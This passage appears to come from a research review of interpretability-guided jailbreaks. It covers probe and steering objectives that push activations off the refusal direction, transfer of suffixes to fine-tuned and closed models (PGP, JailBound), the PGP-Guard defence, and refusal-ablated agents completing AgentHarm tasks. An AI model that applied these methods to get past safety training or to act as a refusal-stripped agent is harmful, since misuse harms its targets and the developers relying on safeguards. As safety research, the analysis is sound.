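|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 91% | 95% | 94% | 85% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 53% | 14% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 40% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 54% | 34% | 53% | 0% |

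The attention figures for Llama and Gemma come from several attempts per request, so the rates for a single attempt are lower. On Qwen, targeting randomly chosen heads in the last layers worked about as well as targeting safety heads, so the 94% does not show that safety heads matter. Almost any added text seems to jailbreak that model.

The gap between the probe and steering versions is odd, because the two aim at nearly the same thing. In these models, the probes' weights pointed almost exactly along r and their constant terms were close to zero. Winninger and colleagues suspect that their steering objective is the cause. A small example supports them by showing that this objective, unlike the probe objective, penalizes a search for going too far. If r·h is 4 for the unaltered request and the target is −4, a candidate that reaches −12 is far into the harmless region, but it misses the target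 by 8, as the unaltered request does, so both get a penalty of 64. With a probe whose input is r·h, the penalty falls from about 4 for the unaltered request to almost nothing at −12.

### How strong the comparison with GCG is

Llama 3.2 1B gives the clearest comparison because GCG was tried 245 times there, with 13 successes. On Llama 3.2 3B, GCG failed in all 24 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be as high as about 12%, which is still far below the probe's 80%.

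The 53% on Gemma appears to be GCG's result with ten attempts per request, since the appendix gives that figure for ten attempts and 20% for one. Ten independent attempts at 20% each would succeed at least once on 89% of requests, so GCG's failures must have been concentrated in particular requests. If the probe's 84% comes from single attempts, its lead over GCG on Gemma is larger than the table shows.

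Training the probes took about 15 minutes per model, and the probe search then took between 6 seconds and 4 minutes to produce a jailbreak. The paper lists GCG's times as thousands of minutes, but the unit is probably seconds. Converted from seconds to minutes, the times nearly match the 35 to 94 minutes per attempt that the appendix reports for the same models. If the unit is seconds, the probe search was about 14 times as fast as GCG on Gemma and roughly 300 times as fast or more on Qwen and the smaller Llama. Some of the speedup comes from stopping the computation early, since some attacks needed only the first third of the model.

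To judge success, the researchers removed explicit refusals with a word list, had a language model score the remaining replies, and checked ambiguous cases by hand. They used these steps because a reply's opening or a classifier's label could be misleading. Under GCG, one of Gemma's replies offered a tutorial in its first sentence and refused in its second. A classifier trained to detect harmful content flagged a joke script with no usable information and missed a reply the researchers considered harmful.

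This procedure is more careful than most, but its verdicts are still uncertain. In his later paper, Winninger used two model judges that agreed 84% of the time, and he found neither clearly better. He asks how to grade bomb-making instructions whose main ingredient is soap. The word list and the judge can't be used to resolve that question, and the answer affects the results for Subspace Rerouting more than those for GCG, because Subspace Rerouting produces more varied replies.

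Two other features of the test may have favoured the new method. The test requests and the 60 harmful requests in the probes' training data both came from AdvBench, and the two sets probably overlap. The search can also produce many suffixes in one run. A 16-second run on Llama 3.2 1B produced 160, of which 92 worked. The suffix with the lowest loss failed, so results depend on how many suffixes the attacker may try for each request.

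### Recovery in later layers

To find out how many layers the search must target, Winninger and colleagues added three tokens to each request on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. With a single probe at layer 5, the search always moved the activation into the harmless region at that layer, but no jailbreak attempt succeeded. The activation returned to the harmful region within a few layers, and the model refused.

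With a second probe at layer 14, 54% of attempts succeeded. In the successful attempts, the probability of "harmless" stayed around 0.6 through the middle layers and rose at the end, while in the failed ones it collapsed in the middle layers. With a third probe at layer 10, every attempt succeeded, and the probability stayed close to 1 from layer 5 onwards. The same model's success rate in the main comparison was 88%, so the 100% shouldn't be taken as a general rate.

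The model's structure may explain the recovery. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so a suffix doesn't change the activations over the words of the request at any layer. Even if the last token looks harmless at layer 5, attention in later layers can carry evidence of harm from the request to that token. This fits what Chowdhury and colleagues found in roleplay jailbreaks, where the contrast between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong in the request and faded only near the reply.

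The researchers' explanation is that the model's representation of harm has not settled by layer 5. From about two-thirds of the way through the models, the refusal directions of different layers were nearly identical, and a probe trained at one late layer worked well at others. A prompt that looks harmless at layer 10 is therefore likely to look harmless at layer 14. The search made its fastest progress at early layers because they are easier to change, but those changes are less likely to last through later layers.

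The experiment varied the number of layers and their depth together, and no search targeted layer 14 alone, so it can't show whether three probes are necessary or one late probe would be enough. Winninger and colleagues say they didn't have time to compare enough strategies to draw a conclusion.

A linear probe at a single layer (layer 10 of 64) was enough for Mechanistic AutoDAN to succeed on 82% of requests. But that search reworded a long jailbreak prompt and tested the best candidate on the full model in every round. A gradient search with three free tokens has much more freedom to find inputs that change the probe's output at one layer and little else.

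Models can also recover in a different way, while writing a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from the task they were answering. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering was still active. It explicitly restarted like this in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did so less often. The experiment did not involve refusals, but it suggests that a change that lasts through every layer at the end of the prompt may still not last through the whole reply.

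Cakar and colleagues tested breadth in another way, by running GCG's search on Llama 2 7B with the refusal direction in place of the target string and varying how many layers and tokens the objective covered. Most versions of the objective pushed the activations' component along this direction towards zero, and one pushed it below zero. The table shows two measures of success, the share of replies without a refusal phrase and the share that the HarmBench classifier judged harmful.

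| Objective | No refusal phrase | Judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% |
| Target string (GCG) | 76% | 0% |
| One layer, one token | 84% | 4% |
| One layer, one token, below zero | 81% | 3% |
| One layer, all tokens | 81% | 1% |
| All layers, one token | 76% | 0% |
| All layers, all tokens | 91% | 1% |
| Direction removed by editing activations | 98% | 62% |

Measured by refusal phrases, the broadest objective did best. Cakar and colleagues suggest that refusal may be spread across layers and positions, but they also note that a broader objective may simply give the search better gradients. The classifier's results support neither explanation, because no suffix scored above 4%. The model could give the disallowed help, since editing its activations produced it 62% of the time. The suffixes seem mainly to have changed the wording of the replies.

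These poor results don't contradict the success of Subspace Rerouting. Cakar and colleagues looked for one suffix that would work on every request, used a short search and attacked a larger model, while Winninger and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each request. Model size may matter, and Winninger and colleagues tested nothing above 3 billion parameters. Soft-GCG's success rate on the Gemma 3 family fell from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. The larger models may need a longer search, or they may be harder to influence with a suffix.

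### Prompts compared with steering

Steering can set an activation to any value, including values that no text would produce. Winninger and colleagues compared steering with changes to the prompt on Llama 3.2 1B. They recorded activations for 60 harmful requests under four conditions: unaltered, with random tokens added, with successful suffixes from the steering version of their search, and with direct edits to the activations at the four layers that the search had targeted.

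The suffixes kept the activations on the harmless side of the refusal direction throughout the model, including at layers the search had not targeted. Under direct editing, the activations moved to the harmless side at each edited layer, then drifted back towards refusal until the next edit. In the later layers, the distribution of activations with the suffixes was about as similar to that of the unaltered requests as the distribution with random tokens was, while the edited activations remained clearly separate.

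Part of this result was bound to happen, because activations produced by a suffix come from actual text and so resemble those of other text more than edited activations do. The comparison also uses only suffixes that worked, and it gives the search a stronger steering target than it gives the edits. The drift is the most informative finding because it suggests that later layers partly undo an edit even when they preserve the effect of a suffix.

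In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a stronger separation in which, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering does. There are only finitely many prompts of a given maximum length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector to one point would land on another only by coincidence. The proof expresses the distance between a steered and an unsteered activation as a smooth function of the model's parameters and shows that the parameters for which this distance is zero have probability zero. The result also covers steering vectors computed as a difference of averages, such as the refusal direction.

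Exact equality is a demanding standard, however. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, but there are fractions as close to it as one likes. An attacker only needs a prompt that comes close enough to have the same effect, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of whether one exists for future work.

Their experiments on three models of up to about 1 billion parameters are more relevant. An algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations recovered every unsteered prompt, but when the activations were steered, it found no match even for the first token. The team also put examples of answered harmful requests before a new one. With 32 or 64 examples, the models often complied, but their activations had moved further from the steered ones, so the prompts must have overcome refusal in some way other than by reproducing the steered activations.

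The two studies are compatible because Subspace Rerouting requires much less than a full match. It matches one component of the last token's activation at a few layers and leaves thousands of others unconstrained. Winninger and colleagues write that interventions can now easily be turned into changes to the input, but this goes further than their evidence, since the steering version jailbroke Llama 3.2 1B on only 53% of requests.

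*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points to one reason why the match is hard. It found that instructions in a prompt change activations differently from common steering methods, which add the same vector at every token. Steering worked better when its strength varied from token to token. Success under steering is therefore weak evidence that a prompt would succeed. Mishra and colleagues report an extreme case. On a version of Llama 3 8B trained to withstand disturbances to its activations, steering succeeded 91% of the time and a simple text-only attack never did, as measured by refusal phrases.

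### Training data about hacking, and answers that lost the request

The search is limited by how well the probes represent harm, and these probes were trained on AdvBench. Winninger and colleagues found that 46% of its requests concern cybersecurity. This skew is the likely source of the Python classes with explosive names described earlier.

Other answers also drifted from the request. Llama responded to nearly all the requests about bombs with recipes for cakes with an "explosion" of flavours. The drift was worst when the added text came before the request or was almost as long as the request, because it then changed the meaning of the whole prompt. Even short suffixes could change the meaning. About 30% of the five-token suffixes from the steering version formed readable phrases, and some of these asked the model to treat the subject lawfully or responsibly, so it answered a milder question.

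The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless edit of it, which keeps phrasing from revealing which requests are harmful but doesn't broaden the topics. In his later paper, Winninger merged five collections into 1,271 harmful prompts, grouped them by meaning and kept 720 that covered the groups more evenly. He then randomly assigned each pair to English, French, Chinese or Japanese. On Qwen 3 8B, linear probes were over 95% accurate on a narrower, mostly English set and did much worse on the new one. The safety model Llama Guard 3 scored about 82% on the multilingual pairs.

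Winninger concludes that refusal is linearly separable only in narrow settings. Errors in the data could account for some of the drop in the probe's accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the harmless versions and the translations, and in the paper's example, it translated a request about stealing card details into a Japanese request about protecting them. A probe that correctly classified this sentence as harmless would be marked wrong. Such errors could also explain why Llama Guard's accuracy fell from 91% on the English pairs.

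### Finding words that trigger refusal

The same search can run in reverse to find text that strengthens a signal, which Winninger and colleagues call the *reverse-lens*. They gave Llama 3.2 1B the opening of a question about how to create something, left the last word blank and searched for words that brought the activation closer to the refusal direction. One run returned words such as "malware", "scam" and "hostage", and another returned mostly slurs.

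The name refers to the logit lens, an older tool that shows which output tokens a direction makes more likely. Applied to the refusal direction in the same model, the logit lens gives words like "cannot" and "neither". The reverse search finds words in the prompt that activate the direction, which is useful evidence when the direction's meaning is in dispute. The words it found are harmful or offensive, which fits the view that the direction partly represents harm in the request. But the blank in the prompt allowed only things that one can create, and about one run in three gave a clear result.

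The researchers also tried a sparse autoencoder feature in GPT-2 small that other researchers had already linked to firearms. The search found "handguns", "weapon" and "gun" without using a collection of example texts. Only about one run in five worked, and the others usually stayed at zero activation. An inactive feature gives no gradient, so the gradient can't guide the search until it happens to try a word that activates the feature.

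Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT with this difficulty in mind. It first builds several short texts from likely next words, without gradients, then switches to gradient-guided swaps once it has promising starting points. On features from Gemma 2 2B, it consistently found stronger activations than GCG and two other methods. Cardoso and colleagues argue that constructing inputs, unlike searching a large body of text for examples, allows separate tests of two properties that always occur together in the text. A developer could use such a search to check a harmfulness probe before relying on it. If the inputs that raised the probe's score most were all about scripts and passwords, they would directly reveal its bias towards hacking.

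## Transfer to models whose internals are hidden

To use a probe against a commercial service that hides its activations, an attacker has to search for prompts on an open model and hope they also work on the closed one. The transfer results for Mechanistic AutoDAN and SCAV are mixed.

Transfer should be easier between related models, and many private models are based on public ones. Companies often download an open model, fine-tune it on their own data and keep the result private. In December 2025, Tan and colleagues tested how much the public original reveals about the private version.

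### A private model with a public original

In Tan and colleagues' setting, the attacker has the original model's weights and knows that the company built its private model from it. The attacker doesn't know the company's data or training method, and can't query the private model while preparing the attack. Tan and colleagues call the original model "pretrained", which usually means before safety training, but they use it for the chat model as its developer released it, which already refuses harmful requests. They ask whether weaknesses in those refusals survive when another company trains the model for a new job.

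It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows which model a service was built on, because some companies advertise it and the paper cites tests that identify it from the service's answers with over 90% accuracy.

The team fine-tuned eight chat models from five developers separately on each of five public datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. The 40 resulting models stood in for private ones. They still refused nearly all plain harmful requests. GCG suffixes found on an original model worked better on the models fine-tuned from it than suffixes found on unrelated models did.

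### Predicting which jailbreaks survive

The researchers then tested whether the original model's activations could be used to predict which jailbreaks would still work after fine-tuning. They ran GCG on the original for 400 harmful requests, stored the activations of the resulting prompts and tried the prompts on the fine-tuned versions. They labeled a prompt 1 if it worked on both the original and the fine-tuned version. The probe was a linear support vector machine, which uses a weighted sum like the logistic probe but chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between the classes. They trained it on results from four of the fine-tuned versions and tested it on the fifth.

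For Llama 2 7B, accuracy levelled off at about 75% or higher from around the 15th of 32 layers. This held even when the fifth version was the mathematics model and the other four had not been trained on mathematics. Accuracy rose similarly with depth for the other original models.

The 75% accuracy is hard to judge. In a separate test, GCG prompts from Llama 2 7B worked on both models for only 24% of requests, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right about 76% of the time. The team balanced the test set for a related probe so that guessing would score 50%, and probably did the same here. They also required the accuracy to pass a significance test when choosing layers for the attack, so the signal is unlikely to be pure chance.

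Another problem is that any prompt that fails on the original model gets the label 0, whatever happens after fine-tuning, and GCG failed on that model for more than half of the requests. The team calls the prompts successful jailbreaks, but its labelling rule includes another check for success on the original model, which would be unnecessary if the team had already removed the failures. If failures remained in the data, some of the probe's accuracy came from recognising prompts that had never worked. The attack built on these probes is better evidence, because the team tested it on 100 new requests.

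### Two projections in one objective

The attack, Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), combines two kinds of probe. The first separates prompts that jailbreak the original model from prompts that fail on it. The second separates prompts that transfer to a fine-tuned version of that model from prompts that don't. The attacker trains or downloads M fine-tuned versions as stand-ins for the private model and uses one probe of the second kind for each.

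Let dₗ be the change in the activation at layer l when the attacker adds text to the request. Let uₗ be the first probe's direction, and vₗₘ the direction of the transfer probe for stand-in m, all scaled to length 1. The search tries to maximise

J = (1/|L|) Σₗ [ dₗ·uₗ + λ (1/M) Σₘ dₗ·vₗₘ ],

where L is the set of layers with sufficiently accurate probes. Each product is a projection, which measures how far the added text has moved the activation along a direction. The first term rewards prompts that should jailbreak the original, the second rewards prompts that should survive fine-tuning, and λ sets the balance.

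Tan and colleagues say that they combine the stand-ins' effects instead of collapsing their probes into a single direction. The formula does collapse them, because the average of several projections is the projection onto the average direction:

J = (1/|L|) Σₗ dₗ·(uₗ + λv̄ₗ)

Here v̄ₗ is the average of the transfer directions. In effect, the search uses one linear probe per layer and ranks candidates by the probes' raw outputs.

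Unlike earlier objectives, this one has no upper limit, so a large movement along u can make up for a lack of movement along v̄. It also has no equivalent of SCAV's distance term, which keeps the activation near that of the original request. However, the training prompts all contain harmful requests, and the labels depend on whether the model helped. Drifting towards a harmless question should therefore earn less reward than it would with a probe trained on harmful and harmless prompts.

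The search mutates a pool of added texts and returns the one with the highest J. Unlike Mechanistic AutoDAN, it never checks whether any model answers, so the success of each final prompt depends directly on the ranking.

### How often the prompts transferred

The team counted a request as a success if the prompt worked on both the original model and the fine-tuned version, and averaged the results over the five versions. In the table, "kept" is the share of a method's successful jailbreaks on the original model that also worked after fine-tuning. It is calculated from the paper's two sets of results.

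| Original | GCG | SCAV | PGP | SCAV kept | PGP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 28.0% | 69.6% | 54% | 80% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4% | 26.2% | 62.6% | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 36.8% | 75.8% | 58% | 79% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2% | 76.4% | 89.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8% | 53.8% | 71.0% | 64% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.0% | 65.6% | 86.2% | 79% | 86% |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4% | 42.6% | 67.2% | 55% | 67% |
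| Baichuan 2 7B | 39.6% | 70.8% | 85.6% | 83% | 86% |

PGP leads because it jailbreaks the original models more often and a larger share of its jailbreaks transfer. On Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on 87% of requests to the original, compared with 52% for SCAV. If only 54% of those jailbreaks had transferred, as with SCAV, PGP would have scored 47% instead of 70%. On DeepSeek and Baichuan 2, SCAV's prompts transferred almost as well as PGP's, so most of PGP's lead there comes from jailbreaking the original more often. PGP also had the advantage of four fine-tuned stand-ins, which the other methods did not use.

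Two annotators read 50 of the replies that the automatic judge had counted as successes against a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. They found specific, usable harmful content in 74% of them. The rest addressed the request but contained nothing usable. By this stricter standard, the success rate on that model would fall from 69% to about 51%.

The main experiments used small, older models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters and release dates in 2023 or 2024. Success rates were similar on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters (58% to 85%) and somewhat lower on two models with 70 billion (52% to 64%). The team fine-tuned the 70-billion models only with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones. This may have left those models closer to their originals. Additional training on human preferences lowered success by 5 to 13 percentage points. The team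 made all the "private" models itself and did not attack any commercial products, which may have their own filters and system prompts.

### Which parts of the attack matter

To separate the effect of the objective from that of the search method, Tan and colleagues also used J as the objective in a gradient search like GCG's. On the five descendants of Llama 2 7B, this version succeeded on 52% to 65% of requests, compared with 21% to 27% for GCG with its usual target string. The probe objective therefore helps under both kinds of search, although the mutation search succeeded more often, on 66% to 78% of requests.

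GCG succeeded only 46% to 50% of the time, even when the researchers ran it directly on the fine-tuned models with full access. GCG and PGP have different objectives, so this result doesn't show that hiding a model's weights offers no protection. A fair test would run PGP directly on the fine-tuned model. In the closest available test, PGP queried the private model to collect labels for its probes, which raised its success rate to between 75% and 85%.

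The choice of probe mattered most. The next table shows results for one fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B.

| Probe | Accuracy | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.3% | 44% |
| Linear support vector machine | 77.4% | 69% |
| Non-linear (RBF kernel) | 80.5% | 2% |
| Non-linear (Nyström approximation) | 82.7% | 3% |

The two most accurate probes produced almost no working jailbreaks. This may be because they have no single direction to use in the objective. They classify an activation by its closeness to training examples, so their output can become flat or misleading once the search moves away from those examples. Tan and colleagues instead suggest that the non-linear transformation alters the model's safety alignment, but this is less likely because a probe doesn't change the model.

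These failures are also the best available evidence that a probe can guide a search. Reversing the ranking made no clear difference to Mechanistic AutoDAN on two models, but here changing only the probe reduced the success rate from 69% to 2%. The starting texts alone can't explain the 69%, unless the non-linear probes steered the search away from good prompts. A run with random selection could rule that out.

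The transfer directions are less well tested. Success rose from 56% to about 65% as λ increased, but with 100 requests that difference could be due to chance. The team never set λ to zero, so it is unclear how well the attack would work with the first probe alone.

Finally, the researchers searched for prompts on models other than the one the private model was derived from. Success was usually highest when the search used the private model's true original, but prompts found on another developer's model often worked more than 60% of the time. Llama 2 13B was the weakest source, with an average success rate of about 37%. Prompts from Qwen 7B worked better on a descendant of DeepSeek 7B than on a descendant of Qwen. Knowing a private model's ancestry therefore helps an attacker but isn't essential, and much of what PGP finds must work on chat models of this generation in general.

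### Why some suffixes transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that differ between suffixes that transfer and those that don't. Three of their measures use the refusal direction v. Let a be the activation for the request alone and a′ the activation with the suffix added.

- *Refusal connectivity*, a·v, is how far the request lies along the refusal direction before the attack.
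- *Suffix push*, a·v − a′·v, is how far the suffix moves the activation back along that direction.
- *Orthogonal shift* is the size of the suffix's effect at right angles to v.

If v = (1, 0), a = (5, 1) and a′ = (2, 5), the connectivity is 5, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

The team ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 requests on each of four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model, and used regression to see which measures predicted success.

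Suffix push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more. A one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by about 37 on Llama 2. Higher connectivity made requests harder to jailbreak on three of the four models. Orthogonal shift had smaller effects, positive on two models and negative on the other two. Similarity in meaning between the two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

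Together, the three measures explained 50% to 69% of the variation on three models but only 19% on Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 was the most resistant of the four, so the refusal direction explained the least variation on the model where an attacker would need the most help.

Measures that predict a suffix's success have also helped only slightly when added to the search objective. Ball and colleagues added a reward for suffix push to GCG's objective on Llama 3.2. The share of successful combinations rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but fell to about 1% with the two heaviest weights. A reward for orthogonal shift raised success from 1.5% to 2.7% at best. The search may have increased the push without producing the other properties that make suffixes succeed.

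The researchers also tested suffixes found on one model against another. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen much more often than Qwen's worked on Llama 3.2. Perhaps a suffix that overcomes strong refusal training also overcomes weaker training. But Llama 3.2 also resisted most of the suffixes found on it, so it would probably have resisted Qwen's regardless of their quality. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found a similar asymmetry using simulated conversations instead of suffixes. The largest open model in that study was much less vulnerable to attacks developed on other models, and success against weak models did not necessarily carry over to strong ones. Attacks found on a small open model may therefore fail against a large closed one.

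### Making an open model more like the target

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured how similar two models are by comparing how they group harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 prompts, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. Two models are similar if these lists overlap heavily. The method doesn't require matching individual activation entries, so it works on models of different sizes.

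One study compared 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, using 10,329 jailbreak prompts and ten replies to each. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs also transferred well. The analysis averages the two directions of transfer, so it can't detect the asymmetry that Ball and colleagues observed.

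Angell and colleagues then increased the similarity between models by training one open model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. This improved jailbreak transfer in all three pairs, both for jailbreaks from an existing collection and for those found by a new search on the imitating model. An attacker may therefore be able to make an open model more similar to a private one by training it on the private model's ordinary answers, without knowing which model the private one was built from. But all three targets were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether imitation would make a small model similar enough to a leading commercial one for jailbreaks to transfer. They conclude that refusal training alone can't solve the problem and favour separate classifiers outside the model. They also warn that using weak judges inflates measured transfer.

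### Closed commercial models

There is little evidence on current closed models, and the most recent study, *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does not use a probe. Wu, Wang and colleagues optimised prompts on Qwen 2.5 14B to make answer-like openings more probable and refusal-like ones less so. One version of the search favoured prompts for which small changes barely affected this objective, and the other favoured prompts for which they affected it strongly. They then tried the prompts unchanged on other models.

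| Closed model | Stable version | Sensitive version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.5% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.9% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.2% | 56.8% |

The newest models in the table date from November 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable than its predecessor, so resistance did not improve steadily even within one family. Wu and colleagues can't separate the effects of the models' training from those of the filters around them.

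It is also unclear how much the optimisation contributed. A language model trained to write jailbreaks produced the starting prompts, and the paper doesn't report their success rates on the closed models. On open models of 6 to 9 billion parameters, the starting prompts alone succeeded 16% to 40% of the time. Optimisation probably helped, since the rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 21% to between 34% and 48%, but much of the success on the closed models could still come from the starting prompts.

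The sensitive version transferred better to every model tested, even though the stable version was more successful on the open model, Qwen 2.5 14B. Zou and colleagues also found in their GCG runs that a better score on the open model did not mean better transfer.

How well a jailbreak transfers depends heavily on the kind of prompt. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested prompts found on Qwen 3 8B against o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GCG's suffixes succeeded 2% to 3% of the time, AutoDAN's readable prompts about 15%, and the paper's own method, which trains a model to write jailbreaks, 64% to 71%. GCG had done far better on early closed models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites transfer rates above 85% on GPT-3.5 and above 45% on GPT-4. *TAO-Attack* reached 82% on GPT-3.5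 Turbo with an improved suffix, but its rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low.

PGP and Mechanistic AutoDAN both produce readable text, so their prompts may transfer better than GCG's. Neither paper reports a test on a closed commercial model. The main evidence that probe-guided attacks work on such a model is SCAV's result on GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

### PGP-Guard

Tan and colleagues also propose a defence, PGP-Guard, for companies that fine-tune a public model. Before fine-tuning, the company uses a secret key to rearrange the model's weights without changing its behaviour. The attacker still has the public version but not the key. On descendants of four originals, PGP's success rate fell from 67–89% to 18.2–31.2%. Across all eight originals, it was 16.4–33.8% with the defence.

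PGP-Guard had little effect on ordinary performance. Accuracy on school mathematics was 29.3% with the defence and 28.3% without it, and the share of valid code fell by three to four percentage points.

The authors argue that the rearrangement gives the private model different internal representations, so that weaknesses in the public one no longer carry over. It is hard to see how this would work. The first part of the rearrangement shuffles the hidden units inside each MLP. In a simple MLP with output W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, a permutation matrix P changes the weights to

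W₁′ = PW₁, b₁′ = Pb₁, W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ.

The function σ acts on each unit separately, so Pᵀ undoes the shuffle and the MLP's output doesn't change. The second part rescales numbers inside each attention head and applies the inverse scaling elsewhere, which should leave the attention output unchanged too. The residual stream is the sum of these outputs, so it stays the same at every layer. PGP's probes would therefore read the same activations, and every jailbreak would work as well as it does on the public model.

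Any protection must then arise during fine-tuning. Shuffling the hidden units can't provide it, because standard training methods treat all units alike. Apart from rounding and random variation, full fine-tuning of the shuffled model would produce a shuffled copy of the model that fine-tuning the original would produce.

Rescaling can lead fine-tuning to a different final model, perhaps one further from the public original. Suppose the model stores a weight q as q′ = aq. The gradient for q′ is 1/a times the gradient for q, so a plain gradient step changes q by 1/a² times the usual amount. With a = 0.5, q moves four times as far. But performance on harmless tasks barely changed, while the attack's success fell by about two-thirds.

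The earlier test with the wrong original makes this even more puzzling, because prompts from the weakest unrelated source still succeeded about 37% of the time on average, more than PGP achieved against any of the protected groups. A model that starts as an exact functional copy of its original should share at least as many weaknesses with it as with another developer's model.

A possible explanation is that the rescaling did not preserve the models' behaviour exactly. These models encode word order by rotating pairs of numbers in each attention head. The rescaling cancels out only if both numbers in a pair get the same factor, and the paper's formula doesn't require this. If the experiments used different factors within a pair, the rescaling would have damaged the models, and fine-tuning would have had to change them much more than usual to repair them.

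Tan and colleagues concede that an attacker could in principle get around the defence, but consider this infeasible while the protected model stays private. To test which part of the defence reduces transfer, one could fine-tune one model with only the shuffle, one with only the rescaling, and one with neither but a different random seed. If transfer fell only in the rescaled model, the secret shuffle of hidden units would be irrelevant, and a company might get the same protection by changing how it fine-tunes.

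## Interpretability tools used offensively

Probe-guided search is one of four main ways to turn tools for understanding models against their safeguards. An attacker can also edit a model's weights to remove refusal, steer its activations while it runs, or read refused information from its activations. All four require a model whose internals the attacker can read. Only probe-guided search yields something usable on a model the attacker doesn't control, because it produces text.

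| Use | Access needed | What it changes | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing weights | A copy of the weights | The copy, permanently | Targets of misuse, and people who download the edited copy |
| Steering at run time | Control of the software that runs the model | Activations, while the steering is on | Targets of misuse |
| Reading refused information | Activations | Nothing | Developers who rely on refusal to keep information from users |
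| Searching for prompts | Internals of an open model, during the search | The prompt | Targets of misuse, and developers of any other model on which the prompt works |

Arditi and colleagues showed that weight editing and run-time steering can remove the same direction with identical results. An edited model is easier to share because it is an ordinary file that people can download and run without knowing anything about activations. Steering is easier to adjust or switch off, but every user needs software that applies it. Neither method affects a commercial service that runs its own copy of the weights.

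Steering is also less reliable on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that refusal in such models depends partly on the written reasoning. In one test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, steering reversed refusal in only 39% of cases.

Edited copies may endanger their users. Harabor, Ye and colleagues point out in *Ghost Hunt* that individuals upload most of these copies, and that all of them differ from the original weights. A user therefore can't easily tell whether someone has also added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The team tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along a probe's direction, but this worked no better than steering along random directions.

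### Agents with refusal removed

Arditi and colleagues (2024) thought a successful attack on a chat assistant would have modest consequences, but warned that the harm could grow dramatically once models acted more autonomously. In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (2026), Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues tested removing the refusal direction from agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser. They call the technique steering but also describe it as a "weight level jailbreak", so it belongs in the first row of the table.

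The team altered models from four open-weight families and gave them the harmful tasks in *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark for agents. The unaltered models refused 29% to 85% of the tasks, and the altered ones refused 0% to 3%. Task completion reached 73% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The four families differ considerably in architecture, so the weakness isn't specific to one design. The altered models largely kept their general knowledge, function-calling accuracy and knowledge of hazardous procedures.

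In three of the four families, the altered models also kept their resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. This helps the attacker, because the target of a harmful agent might otherwise hijack the agent with planted instructions. It also suggests that refusing the user and ignoring a third party depend on at least partly different mechanisms.

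The edit's effect depends on how often a model refused beforehand. It could remove at most 29 percentage points of refusal from the family that refused 29% of tasks, whereas the family that refused 85% lost nearly all of its refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) helps explain the low starting points. Using harmful behaviours from the same benchmark, it found that models refused less often when they had tools than in plain conversation, and less often still when asked to act with them. Some of the danger from agents therefore exists before anyone edits the weights.

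Refusal rates are also an imperfect measure of an agent's behavior. *AgentHarm*'s judge counts a response as a refusal only if the whole response is a refusal, and it doesn't count a model that stops because a tool returned incomplete information, so an agent that starts a task and gives up halfway counts as not refusing. Task completion measures danger better. With GPT-OSS-120B's completion at 73% and refusals at 3% or less, roughly a quarter of the harmful work must have failed for reasons other than outright refusal, such as mistakes or unfinished steps.

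*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that a written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the harmful tool calls that models made. It also identified a direction in the activations that reflected the operation a user had requested. Removing this direction affected whether four of the seven models tested made tool calls, but it also affected requests with a neutral operation, so its influence was not specific to harm.

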